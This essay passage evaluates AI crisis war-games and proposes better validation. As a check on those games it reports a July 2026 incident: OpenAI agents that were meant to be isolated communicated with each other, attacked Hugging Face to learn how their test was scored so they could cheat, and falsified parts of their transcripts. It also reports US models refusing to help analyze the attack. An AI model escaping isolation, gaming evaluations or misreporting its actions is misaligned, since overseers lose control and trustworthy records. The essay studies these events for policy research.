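AI exercises also have an advantage over games about nuclear war. Their designers can check them against records of real incidents, because AI systems already break rules, get out of test environments and attack other computers. Designers of nuclear games can only check players' behavior against crises that stopped short of nuclear use.

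### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with their usual safeguards turned off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

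The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, and the two companies began a joint investigation. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026) describes these first responses.

Attribution was a problem, as it had been in Robot Insurgency, but a smaller one. RAND's players spent the first turn unsure whether they faced China, terrorists or an AI. Hugging Face announced from the beginning that AI agents had attacked it, but did not know who ran them until OpenAI supplied the answer. Smith and colleagues' players had wanted the government to be able to trace such attacks, perhaps with the help of AI companies. The incident supports the idea that AI companies could help, since OpenAI had the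 records, but it is less reassuring about cases where the developer keeps quiet. Some details took longer to settle. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face was still correcting its account of other organizations' involvement on 30 July.

The scenario was less accurate about motives. RAND's rogue agents did not communicate with people, so the players asked for experts who could work out what the agents wanted. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the real agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A more realistic second turn might give players an hour to decide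 what to believe in a huge record that is mostly readable but contains a few falsehoods.

RAND also put the National Security Council at the center of its crisis. But in the July 2026 attack, two companies made the first decisions, and Congress became involved more slowly. On 31 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to request a briefing. They were especially concerned that the company seemed not to have detected and stopped the agents in real time. Intelligence Rising, which has teams for companies as well as governments, is closer to this pattern than RAND's exercise, with its single committee.

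Hugging Face asked leading American AI models to help analyze the attack, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Some of RAND's players had argued that the government would need AI to defend against AI attacks, but none of the capabilities or plans that Smith and colleagues list deals with defensive tools that refuse to work in an emergency. The defenders' own software produced the kind of surprise that Schelling hoped an opposing player would provide.

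The players' wish for a way to shut down selected systems seems more reasonable after the incident. Chris Krebs, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency during Donald Trump's first term, told Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that an organization should know whether it can spot an AI in its network and shut it down fast. Krebs was talking about companies and RAND's players had to protect a whole country, but both would need to find the affected machines first.

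One incident is a limited check on any of these exercises. The real agents did not kill anyone or take over factories. They took about 17,600 actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. An attack this small cannot show whether RAND was right about a catastrophic one, but it is a better test of assumptions that apply at any scale, such as who holds the evidence and who can act first.

The scenario's dates should count little for or against the exercise. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, not long before a real group of AI agents attacked an outside company. But the designers, not the players, chose the date and the rogue agents, much as SIGMA's designers probably chose the date of the Marine landing.

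More cases should become available. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to record such incidents systematically and submit the worst ones for independent investigation. With enough well-described incidents, researchers could compare role-play results with what actually happened, as Kesten Green did with other conflicts.

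### When the sponsor needs a result

People who pay for an exercise often want a particular result. Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military game, is a well-documented example of what can happen when they do. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Joint Forces Command, the Pentagon organization that ran it, wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations," its concept for winning a war quickly by coordinating military force with diplomacy, information and economic pressure.

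The command had already had one dispute over a game. In a 2001 exercise, Control told Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general commanding Red, that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. War on the Rocks reports that the command then told Congress the exercise had corroborated its ideas. Van Riper objected and was promised an honest game with free play the following year. The Spokesman-Review reports that General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, repeated that promise in public, saying that Van Riper had "the opportunity to win here."

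Van Riper again commanded Red, an invented country on the Gulf. Blue, the American side, gave Red an ultimatum and moved warships into the area. Red attacked first and defeated Blue's naval force in ten minutes. Control then reversed much of the result, as Van Riper describes in his memorandum of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. A retired naval officer had judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. Control ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. The number depended on how many ships Blue needed to continue.

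From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. Control had Red switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that remained in the way. It refused to let Red use the chemical weapons that were part of Van Riper's strategy. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, Control scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Van Riper's character, so Control revealed his location every day until Blue killed him on schedule.

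Control had practical reasons for some of this. The computer game was connected to live training at nine sites, where real troops were scheduled to make landings and parachute drops. If Blue had stopped after losing its ships, those troops could not have continued as planned. Restarting a game for training is reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat events after the restart as evidence that Blue's ideas worked. The command's plan made that mistake easy because it defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, with no provision for rejecting it.

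Van Riper had an interest in how people saw the game, but Joint Forces Command's report also acknowledged that scripting had ensured a Blue victory. His early success also calls for caution, because Control had let Blue's ships reach the Gulf without interference before Red attacked. The computer model also wrongly prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down incoming ones. The naval expert reduced Blue's losses by one ship to allow for this, so the error does not explain the defeat.

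The distortion mattered outside the game because Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, asked Kernan afterward what lessons the Pentagon should apply. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003. A researcher requested Van Riper's memorandum in 2013, and the government took eleven years to release part of it.

The published accounts of AI exercises contain nothing like this interference, but a sponsor can also influence an exercise more quietly by choosing its questions. RAND asked its players which issues they needed to understand, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans somebody should write. Those questions produce a to-do list. The players had no budget, so they never had to choose between, for example, a system for tracing AI attacks and more backup power for hospitals. Players in an exercise designed this way are unlikely to conclude that the government already has what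 it needs.

RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Smith and colleagues disclose the funding and state that donors have no influence over the findings. Even fully independent researchers will tend to write scenarios in which an AI crisis happens if they think one is likely. The AI Futures Project has a similar interest in the forecast it published. Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest, so an exercise run by one would need the same scrutiny.

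### Remedies

Designers can reduce these problems in several ways, and they have already tried some of them.

| Remedy | Use in AI exercises | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | RAND has reported four, six and ten runs of different scenarios | Comparisons between different kinds of players |
| Varied assumptions | AI Futures variants; RAND has planned changes to Robot Insurgency | Random assignment and enough runs of each version |
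| Independent Control | RAND's staff run and analyze their own exercises | Outsiders who rule on moves or check the rulings |
| Published records | RAND publishes reports; Adler described his own game | Full transcripts, prepared options and facilitators' instructions |
| Forecasts scored later | Not part of the method in RAND's Robot Insurgency report | Written forecasts about events that can actually happen |

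Varying the assumptions would help most with the finding about attribution. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players the ability to identify the attacker quickly. Suppose RAND ran the scenario ten times and gave that ability to five groups at random. If all five of those groups recommended working with China and only one of the others did, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 21. With four runs, two of each kind, even the largest possible difference would occur by chance one time in three. RAND has already run enough sessions for a ten-run test, but it divided them among nine scenarios.

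RAND used nine scenarios because nobody knows what an AI crisis will look like, and nine scenarios raise more possibilities than one scenario run 52 times. This approach is sensible for finding ideas but much less useful for showing that one policy works better than another.

Independent Control would be harder to arrange, because outsiders would have to understand the scenario well enough to run it. An easier option is to let the designers run the exercise while an observer with no stake in it keeps a full record and can publish any disagreements about rulings. Van Riper's memorandum did some of this for Millennium Challenge, but he was one of the players.

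The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better model in some ways. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They disclosed these terms. They also disclosed that they wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An observer of an AI exercise who hoped to be invited back would face the same pressure.

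Full records would let readers check whether a player had an idea or the facilitator suggested it. The published summary of Robot Insurgency shows that the exercise itself raised attribution, but not who first proposed most of the other measures. Officials may speak less freely if they are named, so the transcripts could leave names out, as the Pentagon's did.

Scored forecasts are the most direct check, and AI exercises suit them better than nuclear games do. Before play, each person could write down the probability that, the next time AI agents break into an outside company, their developer will admit it within a week. Researchers would later count the outcome as 1 if the developer did so and 0 if it did not, then square the difference between the outcome and the forecast. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80 percent would score 0.04 if the developer admitted the break-in within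 the week and 0.64 if it did not.

The players would answer the same forecasting questions again after the exercise. If playing had taught them something true about such crises, their second forecasts should have lower average scores. They might also improve just by reading the scenario, so researchers should randomly choose some people to read it without playing. RAND's players could have made these forecasts in 2025, and the events of July 2026 would have resolved several questions about companies, evidence and the speed of the government's response. The method still wouldn't test forecasts of the worst crises, because someone who forecasts small accidents well can be wrong about a large one.

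### Exercises that claim only to train

Many designers would say that their exercises are meant to prepare people, not to predict events. Girven presents RAND's series as a way for institutions to learn as quickly as the technology changes. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations to "prepare policymakers," company leaders and others for disruption by advanced AI. Like a fire drill, an exercise can be useful without predicting the next emergency. An official who has already argued about shutting down part of the internet may waste less time on basic questions during a real crisis.

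This is a reasonable case for running the exercises, but it holds only if players learn something, remember it and do better because of it. The number of runs and player hours shows how much RAND has done but doesn't measure the exercises' effect. Adler's account is good evidence that an exercise can change how somebody thinks about AI risk, but a vivid one could do so for the worse as well as for the better.

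The designers also disagree about how much time training takes. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, told Axios that his team had tried hard to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work." He and his colleagues also find playing in person more instructive than playing online. RAND's exercises take two hours and require no preparation, so more people can join. One person who had played both a 90-minute AI safety game and the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, thought the two were about equally instructive. Choosing between these formats would require testing what players can do afterward.

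Training can also teach the wrong lesson. In Robot Insurgency, a rogue AI is always behind the mysterious attack. Players may become quicker to consider that explanation, which would have helped in July 2026, but also quicker to believe it when a foreign government is responsible. Designers could guard against this by changing the culprit from run to run. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the lessons of 30 early game events and gives the game two aims, to "illuminate plausible futures" and to educate its players. Those aims can conflict, as they can in nuclear games.

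A fair test of training would give officials a crisis different from any they had played and compare those who had taken part in an exercise with similar officials still waiting for a place. Judges who did not know which officials had taken part could score how quickly each official found the people with the evidence, whether they considered more than one explanation, and whether their orders could be carried out. RAND runs enough sessions to organize such a waiting list.
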